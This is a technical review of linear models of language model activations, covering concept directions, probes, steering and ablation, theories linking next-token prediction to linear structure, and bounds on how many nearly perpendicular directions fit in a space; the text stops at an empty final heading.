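# Concept directions and steering in linear latent-variable models of language model activations

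## Activations, concepts and the linear model

A language model computes its output from long vectors of numbers called activations. Much research on the insides of these models assumes that each vector is roughly a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each concept. This is a linear latent-variable model, where "latent" means that researchers can observe the sum but not the weights directly. If the assumption is right, they can measure how strongly a concept is present, and they can change what the model writes by adding or removing a direction while it runs, which is called steering. How much a change along one direction disturbs other concepts depends on the angles between the directions and on which of several similar quantities one takes to be a concept's strength.

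The idea goes back to word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", is closest to the vector for "Queen", as if a single offset stood for gender. The pattern was inconsistent even then. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on analogy tests of this sort but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

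### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Braun (2025) describes the computation in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and gives each an ID number, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table learned in training turns the ID into a vector, and a second table adds information about the token's position. The vector then passes through the layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks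 a next token, such as "sleeps", appends it to the text and runs again.

The layers add to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_k (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k),

where h_0 is the vector from the lookup tables and k runs from 1 to ℓ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They put its width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. An activation, written h from here on, is the value of the total at one layer and one token position. A text of 50 tokens in a model with 40 layers therefore produces 2,000 activations, each a list of d numbers.

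A single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. A concept that affects the residual stream may therefore do so along any direction. Inside an MLP, individual coordinates do have a special status, because a non-linear function acts on each one separately.

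The architecture makes the residual stream a sum over layers, if one sets aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each layer. The linear model adds the hypothesis that the residual stream is also a sum over concepts. The architecture does not guarantee this, since a layer's output can depend on the concepts in the text in non-additive ways.

### The linear model

Suppose there are m concepts and d coordinates. The model is

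h = Az + b + noise,

or, written out, h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m + b + noise. The symbols are:

- a_i, the concept direction: the vector that concept i contributes when it is present.
- A, the mixing matrix: a table with d rows and m columns, whose columns are the concept directions.
- z_i, the latent coefficient: the weight of concept i in this particular activation. It changes from token to token, while a_i stays fixed.
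- b, an offset common to all activations at that layer.
- The noise: whatever the other terms miss. The name is a convenience, because the leftover may have plenty of structure, for instance from concepts that the model encodes along curves.

"Concept" is a loose term. Barez and colleagues use it for a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable across contexts and need not match any human category. Many papers use the term "feature" instead.

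The equation does not fix the scale of a direction. Doubling a_i and halving z_i gives the same h, so a coefficient is meaningful only once the direction's length is fixed. From here on, every concept direction has length one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that one can also replace the directions with mixtures of them and adjust the coefficients to compensate, which leaves the reconstructed activation unchanged. Requiring that only a few coefficients be nonzero at a time reduces this freedom but does not generally remove it.

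Published versions of the model differ mostly in how they define z. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adds up one vector per concept without weights, so a concept is either in the sum or not. In *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), the entries of z are the log probabilities of the concepts given the text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define z_i as a function of the text alone, whether or not any model computes it. Under this definition, if a model takes a sarcastic compliment at face value, z_i for "sarcasm" is high even though the concept's weight in the activation may be close to zero.

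The claim that real activations follow this pattern is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives the rest of its theory from this single postulate, but most authors claim less. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which models represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, in which models represent some features that way. The equation above is close to the strong version if the noise is small. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues point out in their survey, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features the model represents linearly.

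### Embedding and readout

"Linear" is ambiguous in another way that matters more for steering. Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims that researchers have often treated as equivalent.

Linear representation is a claim about how the concepts go in: for every text, the activation equals Σ z_i a_i. Linear accessibility is a claim about how one gets them out. It holds for concept i if there is a vector b_i, the probe vector, whose inner product with the activation lands within some small tolerance ε of z_i on every text under consideration. (The probe vectors b_i always carry an index; the plain b is the offset.)

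An activation can be a linear function of its concepts even when a linear probe cannot recover them. For example, an activation with two coordinates can represent three concepts, with unit directions along the two axes and along the diagonal halfway between them. If each text contains exactly one of the three, checking which line the activation lies on identifies the concept without error, but that check is not linear. A linear probe for the first concept must give 1 on the first axis and 0 on the second, so its vector must be (1, 0). This probe gives about 0.71 on the diagonal, where it should give 0 because the first concept is absent. Garg and colleagues use this difference between linear representation and linear recovery to derive bounds on superposition, the storage of more concept directions than the activation has dimensions.

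A concept can also be read out linearly without being represented linearly. If the activation for a concept of strength t is (t, t²), the linear probe (1, 0) recovers t exactly, but the activation follows a parabola as t varies, so it can't be written as t times a fixed direction. As Garg and colleagues say, there is still no general account of when linear readout is possible without linear representation.

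Researchers test the two claims with different tools. A probe is usually a simple model, often logistic regression, trained on labelled examples to predict a property from an activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this a decoding probe and contrasts it with an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from the properties. An accurate decoding probe is evidence for linear readout, but it gives little evidence about whether the activation is a sum. The encoding probe is the more natural test of that.

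Results from decoding probes also depend heavily on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and colleagues probed a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. Someone who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model does not store the board linearly. Lee and colleagues therefore ask that any such claim specify the model, layer, concept and data. They also ask for a separate test of whether the model uses what the probe finds, since a probe can pick up information that plays no part in producing the output.

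### Three numbers for one concept

Given an activation and a concept, there are at least three numbers that one might call the concept's strength.

The latent coefficient z_i is the weight of the unit concept direction a_i in the sum. The projection is the inner product a_i·h of that direction with the activation h. The readout is the inner product b_i·h of the probe vector with the activation. If the model has an offset b, one first subtracts b from h or adds an equivalent constant term to the probe. Papers do not always distinguish these quantities. Braun uses the projection to measure a feature's strength. Barez and colleagues write the activation as a weighted sum and add that the projection approximately measures the strength, which is true when the directions are close to perpendicular but can be very inaccurate otherwise.

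Two dimensions are enough to pull the numbers apart. Garg and colleagues illustrate the point with a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not at right angles. Let the cat direction be a_1 = (1, 0) and the happy direction a_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their inner product is 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Leave out the offset and the noise, and take a text with two units of cat and one of happy:

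h = 2a_1 + a_2 = (2.6, 0.8).

The projection onto the cat direction is 2.6, and the projection onto the happy direction is 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2. With the probe vectors b_1 = (1, −0.75) and b_2 = (0, 1.25), the cat readout is 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2, and the happy readout is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

| Quantity | Formula | Cat | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent coefficient | z_i | 2 | 1 |
| Projection | a_i·h | 2.6 | 2.2 |
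| Readout | b_i·h | 2 | 1 |

By projection, the text is nearly as happy as it is about cats. By latent coefficient it is half as happy. The reason is that each projection also collects a share of the other concept. In general

a_j·h = z_j + Σ_{i≠j} z_i (a_j·a_i),

so the cat projection is 2 + 1 × 0.6 and the happy projection is 1 + 2 × 0.6. The inner products a_i·a_j form a table called the Gram matrix, G, and the formula says that the list of projections is Gz. An activation with one unit of happy and no cat at all still has a cat projection of 0.6. An activation with one unit of happy and −0.6 units of cat has a cat projection of exactly zero.

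The probe vectors avoid this because each is perpendicular to the other concept's direction: b_1·a_2 = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and b_2·a_1 = 0. Each also gives 1 on its own concept's direction. When a probe for concept j responds to the direction of another concept i, the number b_j·a_i is the interference. Garg and colleagues call it positive if the presence of concept i raises the reading for concept j, and negative if it lowers it. Accurate linear readout mainly requires these numbers to be small, and the concept directions don't have to be perpendicular to one another.

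So the best probe for cats, b_1, depends on the happiness direction, a_2. If a_2 were (0, 1), the best b_1 would be (1, 0), even though the cat direction would be the same. Training a probe on data may not produce b_1. If happiness never varies separately from cats in the training texts, many other vectors fit those texts equally well.

In the example, the cat probe and the cat direction are about 37 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues prove that the gap can be far larger. Their construction adds one long vector to every concept direction and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. The concept directions then almost coincide, as do the probes, and each direction is nearly perpendicular to its own probe, but the readouts are still accurate. This requires long vectors. If all directions and probes have lengths close to one and the readout is precise, each probe has to line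 up with its own direction, and different concepts have to be nearly perpendicular. The 37-degree gap in the example is possible because the cat probe has length 1.25. The distinction between probes and directions also matters for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. They use one set of weights to read a feature and another to write it, and people have argued over which gives the "true" direction. In Garg and colleagues' account, a feature has both a reading direction and a writing direction.

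Yao and colleagues give a more abstract reason to distinguish directions from probes, because the two transform differently when the coordinates change. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation and direction in the example. The activation becomes (5.2, 0.8) and the cat direction becomes (2, 0). The cat probe's first coordinate must halve, giving (0.5, −0.75), to keep the cat readout at 2. The other readout stays at 1, but the projection onto a unit vector along the cat direction rises from 2.6 to 5.2. It is tempting to swap a direction for a probe because a computer stores both as d numbers.

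### Steering and ablation

To steer is to change activations while the model runs. In the simplest form, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, take as their starting point, one picks a vector v and a strength s and replaces the activation by

h′ = h + s v.

The later layers then compute from h′ instead of the original activation. If v is the concept direction a_i, this intervention adds a direction in the sense of the linear model. In practice a_i is unknown, so researchers usually estimate v from examples, most often as a difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

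Some researchers add a probe vector instead of a concept direction. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) calls this the standard approach for someone who already has a probe, but objects that it treats a vector meant for reading activations as if it were a component of an activation. The probe vector and the concept direction coincide only under special assumptions about the geometry. In the example, adding a_1 does not change the second coordinate, whereas adding b_1 lowers it.

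Successful steering also does not show that a concept is easy to read from the activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which push a model towards carrying out a particular task. It finds tasks where these vectors work even though the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, does not reveal the answer. The logit lens is only one way of reading an activation, and a probe trained for the task might do better. Still, the result is a reason to test steering and reading separately.

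Ablation removes a direction. For a unit vector a, it replaces the activation by

h′ = h − (a·h) a,

an expression that also appears in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) for the part of an activation perpendicular to a given direction. Adding and ablating use a vector differently. Yao and colleagues take as their example the work of Arditi and colleagues (2024) on refusal, the behaviour of declining a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues added a difference-in-means vector at its full length, so the length mattered. To ablate, they first scaled the same vector to length one, so that only the line it lies on counted, and reversing it would have made no difference. After ablation the projection onto a is exactly zero. Whether the latent coefficient is zero too is a separate matter, because the amount that the formula subtracts is the projection.

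## Why next-token prediction can produce a linear mixture of concepts

Training rewards a language model for giving the next token a high probability, and it makes no reference to concepts. Several theories nevertheless derive a weighted sum of concept directions from it. They start from the logarithm of a probability, which in a language model comes from the last step. Write f(x) for the final activation after the model has read the text x, and g(y) for the output vector of token y, which is that token's row in the last matrix. The softmax function gives

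p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens removes Z(x), and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(y|x) / p(y′|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y′)).

So the logarithm of a probability ratio is linear in the activation. If a concept multiplies such a ratio by the same factor whatever else the text is about, it adds a fixed amount to the ratio's logarithm. Adding a fixed vector to the activation has the same effect. The theories give different reasons for concepts to behave this way, and they differ in how they recover vectors from inner products.

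### Word vectors and the random walk

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) used this argument in *RAND-WALK*, before current language models existed, to explain why word vectors can be used to solve analogies. In their model, a hidden "discourse vector" u of length one represents what the text is currently about and drifts in small random steps. At each step, word w appears with probability proportional to exp(u·v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. Nearby words share nearly the same u, so words whose vectors point in similar directions often occur together.

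To turn this into a prediction about text, one has to average over the hidden u. Arora and colleagues assume that the word vectors spread out evenly in all directions, which makes the normalising constant Z nearly the same for almost every u. The probability that w and w′ occur next to each other is then roughly the average of exp(u·(v_w + v_w′)), divided by Z². In d dimensions the exponent is close to a Gaussian variable with variance |v_w + v_w′|²/d, and the average of the exponential of such a variable is the exponential of half its variance. This gives

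log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|²/(2d) − 2 log Z,
log p(w) ≈ |v_w|²/(2d) − log Z.

From these two formulas it follows that, for any words a, b and χ,

log [p(χ|a) / p(χ|b)] ≈ v_χ·(v_a − v_b)/d,

where p(χ|a) is the probability of finding χ near a.

Let a be "king" and b be "queen". The ratio is about 1 when χ is "food", above 1 when χ is "he" and below 1 when χ is "dress". The ratios for "man" and "woman" follow a similar pattern. If the ratios match for every χ, the vectors v_king − v_queen and v_man − v_woman have the same inner product with every word vector, so they must be equal.

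The ratios match only roughly, and the formulas are also approximations. When Arora and colleagues fitted inner products of word vectors to co-occurrence statistics, the average error was 17%, which is larger than the usual gap between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up. They argue that analogies still work because there are far more equations than unknowns. Each of the n words in the vocabulary gives one equation for a difference vector with only d coordinates, so much of the noise averages out, and the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n). With 300 dimensions and the 68,430 words of their Wikipedia vocabulary, this factor is about 0.07, up to a constant. The argument assumes that the noise is unrelated to the main directions of the word vectors.

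Their checks on trained vectors gave fairly good results. For 1,000 random directions u, the normalising constant mostly stayed within 10% of its mean, and the squared length of a word's vector had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of its frequency. But much of the linearity comes from assuming that all pairs in a relation share the same ratios. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives this from the more basic assumption that each word has a list of discrete attributes, each of which affects the surrounding words independently. The logarithm matters here too. Without it, the linear pattern in vectors built from co-occurrence statistics breaks down as the number of dimensions grows.

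*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) builds on the random-walk model to prove a linear relation between a word's vector and the vectors of the words around it. Under this account, the vector of an ambiguous word such as "bank" is a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses.

### Binary concepts and gradient descent

A language model computes vectors for whole contexts as well as for single words. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) describes contexts and tokens with the same set of binary concepts. Each combination of concept values has its own token, so a token determines the value of every concept. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token may be "king" or "queen".

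Switching one concept from off to on, with the others held fixed, changes the output vector g by a vector Δ. There is one Δ for each setting of the other concepts. Jiang and colleagues call a concept linearly encoded if all of its Δs point in the same direction, and they give two reasons why this might happen.

The simpler reason concerns contexts that don't determine the concept, here gender. Suppose the odds of male to female are the same in all of these contexts, for every setting of the other concepts. Then f(x)·Δ is the same number for every gender difference Δ and every such context x. Because the Δs all have the same inner product with each f(x), they coincide within the space that these f(x) span. The condition holds if the concepts are independent of one another, but in real text they often aren't, and Jiang and colleagues describe the condition as stringent.

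Their main result concerns contexts that settle the concept. If a context rules out male tokens, their probability should be zero, but softmax never outputs exactly zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the inner products further apart. The theorem isolates this part of the problem. Let w_1 be the activation for a context that fixes the concept as on and w_0 the activation for one that fixes it as off, and take the loss

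Σ [exp(−Δ·w_1) + exp(Δ·w_0)],

with one term for each Δ. Every Δ faces the same task, which is to have a large positive inner product with w_1 and a large negative one with w_0. Many directions would drive this loss to zero. Gradient descent, however, turns each Δ towards the one direction that separates w_1 from w_0 by the widest margin. That direction depends only on w_1 and w_0, so the cosine between any two Δs tends to 1. This preference among equally good solutions is the "implicit bias" of gradient descent.

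If training also moves w_1 and w_0, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, then Δ lines up with w_1 − w_0 too. In the linear model, w_1 − w_0 lies along the concept direction because it is how the activation changes with the concept. Δ is a probe vector because its inner product with the activation gives the log-odds of the concept. So in this special case, the concept direction and the probe point the same way.

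If two concepts are unrelated, fixing one leaves the odds of the other unchanged, so the resulting change in the activation must be perpendicular to the other concept's Δ. When each concept direction also lines up with its own probe, the two concept directions are perpendicular. The training objective alone does not guarantee this, because a change of coordinates like the one in the cat example changes the angles between concept directions without changing any predictions.

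Jiang and colleagues simulated the model with three to seven concepts, random dependencies between them, and as many dimensions as concepts. The average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97 among output vectors, among activations, and between the two. The equal-odds condition generally fails when dependencies are random, so the result is better evidence for the gradient-descent explanation. Optimisers other than plain gradient descent produced a similar pattern.

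The agreement is much weaker in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Jiang and colleagues took passages in two languages, averaged the difference between their activations, and compared that average with output-vector differences for 27 concepts. For French and Spanish, the four closest concepts were all translations between languages. French–Spanish was the closest, but its cosine was only about 0.35. The output-vector differences of unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. I would not conclude much from that alone, since random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, as Lee and colleagues point out.

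Perfect alignment may also be the wrong thing to expect from finite training on realistic data. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training dynamics of a simple linear network exactly. The network uses squared error instead of softmax, and the data have two concepts, shape and colour. They measure the cosine between the shape direction for red objects and the shape direction for blue ones. After endless training it equals

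(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x is the strength of the shape–colour interaction in the inputs relative to shape itself, and ν_y is the same for the targets. If both are a quarter, the final cosine is 0.6. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction at all. In an image network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, the cosine did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. Yang and colleagues also prove that common non-linear functions inside a network weaken the alignment, and they find evidence of this in Google's Gemma 4.

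### Log-probabilities as coefficients

In Jiang and colleagues' model, the next token reveals every concept. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop that assumption and allow concepts with more than two values and any dependencies among them. A combination of concepts c generates both the context x and the next token y, independently of each other once c is given:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c).

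They conclude that f(x) is approximately a linear function of log p(c|x), a vector with one entry for every complete combination of concepts. Each probability p(c|x), called a posterior, is the probability of combination c given the text x. The number of entries is a problem because 27 binary concepts have 2^27 combinations, or about 134 million, and no linear operation turns their log-probabilities into the log-probability of a single concept.

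*Concept Component Analysis* aims for a more useful version, with one entry for each value of each concept, or 54 entries in the same example:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c_1|x); … ; log p(c_m|x)] + b.

The brackets stack the log-probabilities of all the concepts into one long list. The theorem has three conditions:

- Diverse tokens. There are d + 1 tokens such that subtracting one of their output vectors from the others gives d linearly independent vectors.
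- Contexts that nearly determine the concepts. The entropy H of the concepts given the context, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, approaches zero.
- Smoothly varying posteriors. Swapping one of these tokens for another changes the probabilities of the concepts very little. The total variation distance between p(c|y_j) and p(c|y_0) has to shrink faster than 1/|log(1 − e^(−H))|.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For any combination c,

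log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y).

The left side does not depend on c, so one can average the right side over c with the weights p(c|y). By the softmax formula the left side is also f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x). Writing this down for tokens y_j and y_0 and subtracting gives

(g(y_j) − g(y_0))·f(x) = Σ_c [p(c|y_j) − p(c|y_0)] log p(c|x) + k_j − r_j(x),

where k_j is a constant and r_j(x) collects the terms with log p(c|x, y). The first condition supplies d independent equations of this kind, which one can solve for f(x). If r_j(x) is negligible, f(x) is now linear in the log-probabilities of complete combinations. The second condition comes in at this point. When the context nearly settles the concepts, the probability of a combination is close to the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is close to a sum. The resulting matrix A depends only on the output vectors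 and on how much each token shifts the probabilities of the concepts.

The derivation has two weak points. The first is the removal of r_j(x). *Concept Component Analysis* justifies this step with a lemma, but the lemma bounds the sum containing log p(c|x), which is the term the theorem keeps. Under the third condition, that term also goes to zero, so the approximation can be true but not very informative. Liu and colleagues add a condition that does control r_j(x), but if it holds for all combinations of concepts, Bayes' rule implies that the chosen tokens carry almost no information about the concepts.

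Suppose there is one concept, "female", with probability p given the context and even odds overall, and two tokens, "queen" and "king". If "queen" appears exactly when the concept is on, the linear formula is exact and the log-odds of the tokens equal log(p/(1 − p)). They rise from 4.6 at p = 0.99 to 6.9 at p = 0.999. If each token matches the concept only 90% of the time, the same change in p raises the log-odds only from 2.11 to 2.19, and they can never exceed 2.20. If the tokens are barely informative, their log-odds are almost linear in p itself rather than in its logarithm. The log-probability formula therefore works best when tokens reveal the concepts, as Jiang and colleagues assume, but the third condition favors the opposite.

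The second weak point is the step from combinations to separate concepts. This step is accurate for likely combinations but not for unlikely ones, and the list of logarithms contains both. Suppose that, in a given context, two concepts are both on with probability 0.99 and both off with probability 0.01. Only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, but the product rule gives "both off" a probability of 0.0001, so its logarithm is −9.2 instead of −4.6.

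*Concept Component Analysis* tests the first two conditions empirically. In three of EleutherAI's Pythia models, the differences between output vectors span nearly the whole space. To test the second condition, a probe had to predict which of a concept's two values applied, using the activation of a single word such as "accept" or "accepts". The remaining uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits per concept in the two larger models. But the theorem requires the joint uncertainty over all concepts to be small, and contexts like "The ruler of a kingdom is a" deliberately leave a concept undetermined.

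### Tests on language models

If the theorem is right, it should be possible to undo the mixture. The method in *Concept Component Analysis*, ConCA, learns a linear map from the activation to a list of estimated log-probabilities, and a second linear map back. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but a log-probability of zero means that a concept is certain, so ConCA first applies a function similar to the exponential and is trained so that few of the resulting values are large.

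The researchers trained ConCA and several sparse autoencoders on final-layer activations from 200 million tokens of text, with 32,768 features each. For each of the 27 concepts they also trained a supervised probe, and then measured how well the best-matching feature correlated with its output. The results for ConCA with layer normalisation and for the sparse autoencoder with the highest correlation were:

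| Model | ConCA: correlation | Autoencoder: correlation | ConCA: reconstruction error | Autoencoder: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.65 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 6.0 | 3.1 |

ConCA had the higher correlation in all five models, although the autoencoder reconstructed the activations of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 more accurately. Choosing the best match from 32,768 features produces fairly high correlations even by chance, so the gap between the methods is more informative than the size of either correlation.

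On 113 binary tasks with 4 to 128 examples each, classifiers trained on ConCA's features often did better than those trained on the autoencoders' features, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight other datasets, where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, the ConCA classifiers did better in nearly all cases.

These results show that ConCA is a reasonable way to extract features. They are weaker evidence that the coefficients are log-probabilities, because ConCA also differs from the autoencoders in other ways, including its normalisation. On Pythia-70M, with activations clamped to keep the calculation stable, the exact exponential reached a correlation of about 0.70, against 0.73 for the substitute function, which is slight evidence against the theory.

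Liu and colleagues tested a different consequence. They computed a difference vector and trained a linear classifier for each of the 27 concepts. In LLaMA-2 and Pythia, the matrix of inner products between the difference vectors and the classifiers' weights was close to the identity, so each classifier responded mainly to its own concept and interference was low. This is good evidence for approximate linearity at the last layer, but the result would look the same if the coefficients measured presence instead of log-probability.

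### What the coefficients mean

That difference affects how to interpret a latent coefficient. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a concept is on, off or unknown, and the theorems determine the direction of the change but not its length. The coefficient therefore indicates whether the concept is present, on a scale that may vary with the context. The random-walk model has no separate coefficient for a concept, only a shared offset between the two words of a pair.

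Under *Concept Component Analysis*, the coefficients are log-probabilities of concepts given the text. A mildly sarcastic text and a text that may or may not be sarcastic could therefore get different coefficients, even if a human rater would put both in the middle of a sarcasm scale. A binary concept has two directions, a_on and a_off, with coefficients log p and log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the concept is present. At p = 0.5, both coefficients are −0.69. At p = 0.99, they are −0.01 and −4.6, so the value that is almost certainly true has a coefficient near zero, while the value that is almost certainly false has a large negative one.

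As p varies, this contribution to the activation generally follows a curve. It stays on a straight line if a_off = −a_on, because it then equals a_on times the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The difference between the contributions for two texts with probabilities p and 1 − p also lies along a single direction, a_on − a_off. Pairs of contrasting examples come close to this case, which may be why a concept can look like one direction in such experiments even if its contribution is curved.

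Liu and colleagues interpret steering along such a difference as changing the probability of the concept given the text. This interpretation fails when the push along a_on is large enough to make the coefficient of a_on positive, because the logarithm of a probability cannot be above zero.

### Middle layers

The results for language models concern f(x), the activation that the last matrix multiplies. Lee and colleagues object to using Jiang and colleagues' theorems, and similar ones, to justify claims about earlier layers. This objection matters in practice because most steering is done in the middle of the network. In the studies of sentiment and toxicity that they review, probing and steering worked best in the middle layers and became less effective towards the end.

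The result does not automatically apply to earlier layers. The later layers are non-linear, so they could compute a sum of concepts from an activation that is not itself such a sum. A middle-layer activation also passes information to later positions through attention, so it may contain a good deal of information that is irrelevant to the next token. The log-posterior theorems also assume that the model's probabilities equal the true ones, which Liu and colleagues justify by assuming enough data, a flexible enough model and successful optimisation.

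*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that directions change between layers. It compares the logit lens with a lens fitted to intermediate activations. At the first layer, the fitted lens already ranked the model's eventual prediction first for about 20% of roughly 100,000 tokens. The logit lens recovered almost nothing until the last phase of the computation. Early activations thus contain information about the next token, but not along the directions that the last matrix uses. A direction taken from the output vectors may therefore be a poor choice for steering a middle layer.

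Experiments support linear structure inside the network better than these theorems do. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studied small transformers trained on artificial sequences with several underlying factors, and correctly predicted how many dimensions of the residual stream they would use and how their activations would divide into separate parts. The activations tended to divide this way early in training, even when this made the models' predictions worse. But a part could have several dimensions, with different contexts forming a particular geometric pattern inside it, so the activation was a sum of components from subspaces that were not necessarily single concept directions.

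## Random mixing: how many directions fit and how much they overlap

The theories above give reasons for concepts to have directions, but most don't specify the angles between them. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably has to represent many more concepts than that, so some directions must overlap. The simplest assumption is random mixing, which draws each column of A independently at random, regardless of what the concept means. Training doesn't produce directions this way, but the assumption gives specific numbers for how much directions overlap and how many fit, which researchers can compare with real directions.

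### Overlap and readout noise

Suppose a_1 is a fixed unit direction in d dimensions and a_2 is another drawn uniformly at random. Since all orientations are equally likely, we can rotate the space to make a_1 the first axis, so the overlap a_1·a_2 is the first coordinate of a_2. The squares of a_2's d coordinates add up to one and all have the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/d. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) uses this argument to derive a typical overlap of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the width of many models with several billion parameters, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. The overlaps are approximately Gaussian around zero, so about 95% of pairs are within 1.8 degrees of a right angle.

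Small overlaps add up when a text involves many concepts. Suppose k concepts are active, each with coefficient 1, and each concept's own direction is used as its probe. The readout for concept j is z_j plus the overlaps of a_j with the other active directions. Each overlap has variance 1/d, and because the signs are random, the variances add. The typical error is therefore about √(k/d), or √((k − 1)/d) if concept j is active. For k = 50 and d = 4,096 this is 0.11, so the readout is about 1 ± 0.11 for a concept that is present and 0 ± 0.11 for one that is absent. If a later layer counted every readout above 0.5 as a detection, it would falsely detect about three in a million absent concepts.

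When the coefficients are unequal, the error is √(Σ z_i²/d), so one concept with coefficient 10 causes more noise than fifty concepts with coefficient 1. A large steering vector has the same effect.

All of this assumes that the signs are unrelated. If the fifty active directions overlapped with a_j by 0.01 on average, but mostly with the same sign, the errors would add up to 0.5 instead of cancelling. Systematic overlaps can therefore cause several times as much error as random ones, even when they are smaller than the typical random overlap.

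### How many directions fit

Garg and colleagues call a set of unit directions μ-incoherent if the inner product of any two of them has absolute value at most μ. A short proof shows that random directions have this property when the dimension d is large enough.

Set each coordinate of each direction to +1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin flip. Every direction then has length one, and the overlap of two directions is an average of d independent random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its mean, gives

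P(|a_i·a_j| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one of them exceeds μ is at most the sum of the chances for the separate pairs, a step known as the union bound. That sum is below m² exp(−dμ²/2), so to keep the probability of failure under δ it is enough that

d ≥ (2/μ²)(2 log m + log(1/δ)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Only the logarithm of m appears, so the number of directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

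How impressive this is depends on the overlap one is willing to accept. A suitable set of m directions exists whenever m is at most exp(dμ²/4). For d = 4,096 this gives:

| Largest overlap allowed (μ) | Directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 28,000 |
| 0.15 | 10 billion |
| 0.20 | 6 × 10^17 |

The first row is useless because 4,096 perpendicular directions fit without any overlap. It reflects a weakness in the proof rather than a real limit on how many directions fit. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) also warns that standard results of this type give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions.

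There is also a floor that no arrangement can get under. The Gram matrix G, which lists all the overlaps, has ones on its diagonal and at most d nonzero eigenvalues. These eigenvalues add up to m, so their squares add up to at least m²/d, and this is also the sum of the squared entries of G. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and averaging over the rest shows that the average squared overlap is at least

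(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

Svozil uses this argument, known as the Welch bound, to show that at least one pair must overlap by this much. When m is much larger than d, the lower bound is close to 1/d, the average squared overlap of random directions. Arranging the directions carefully can therefore hardly reduce the average. It can only avoid the largest overlaps or move overlap to pairs of concepts where it does less harm.

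### Recovering the coefficients

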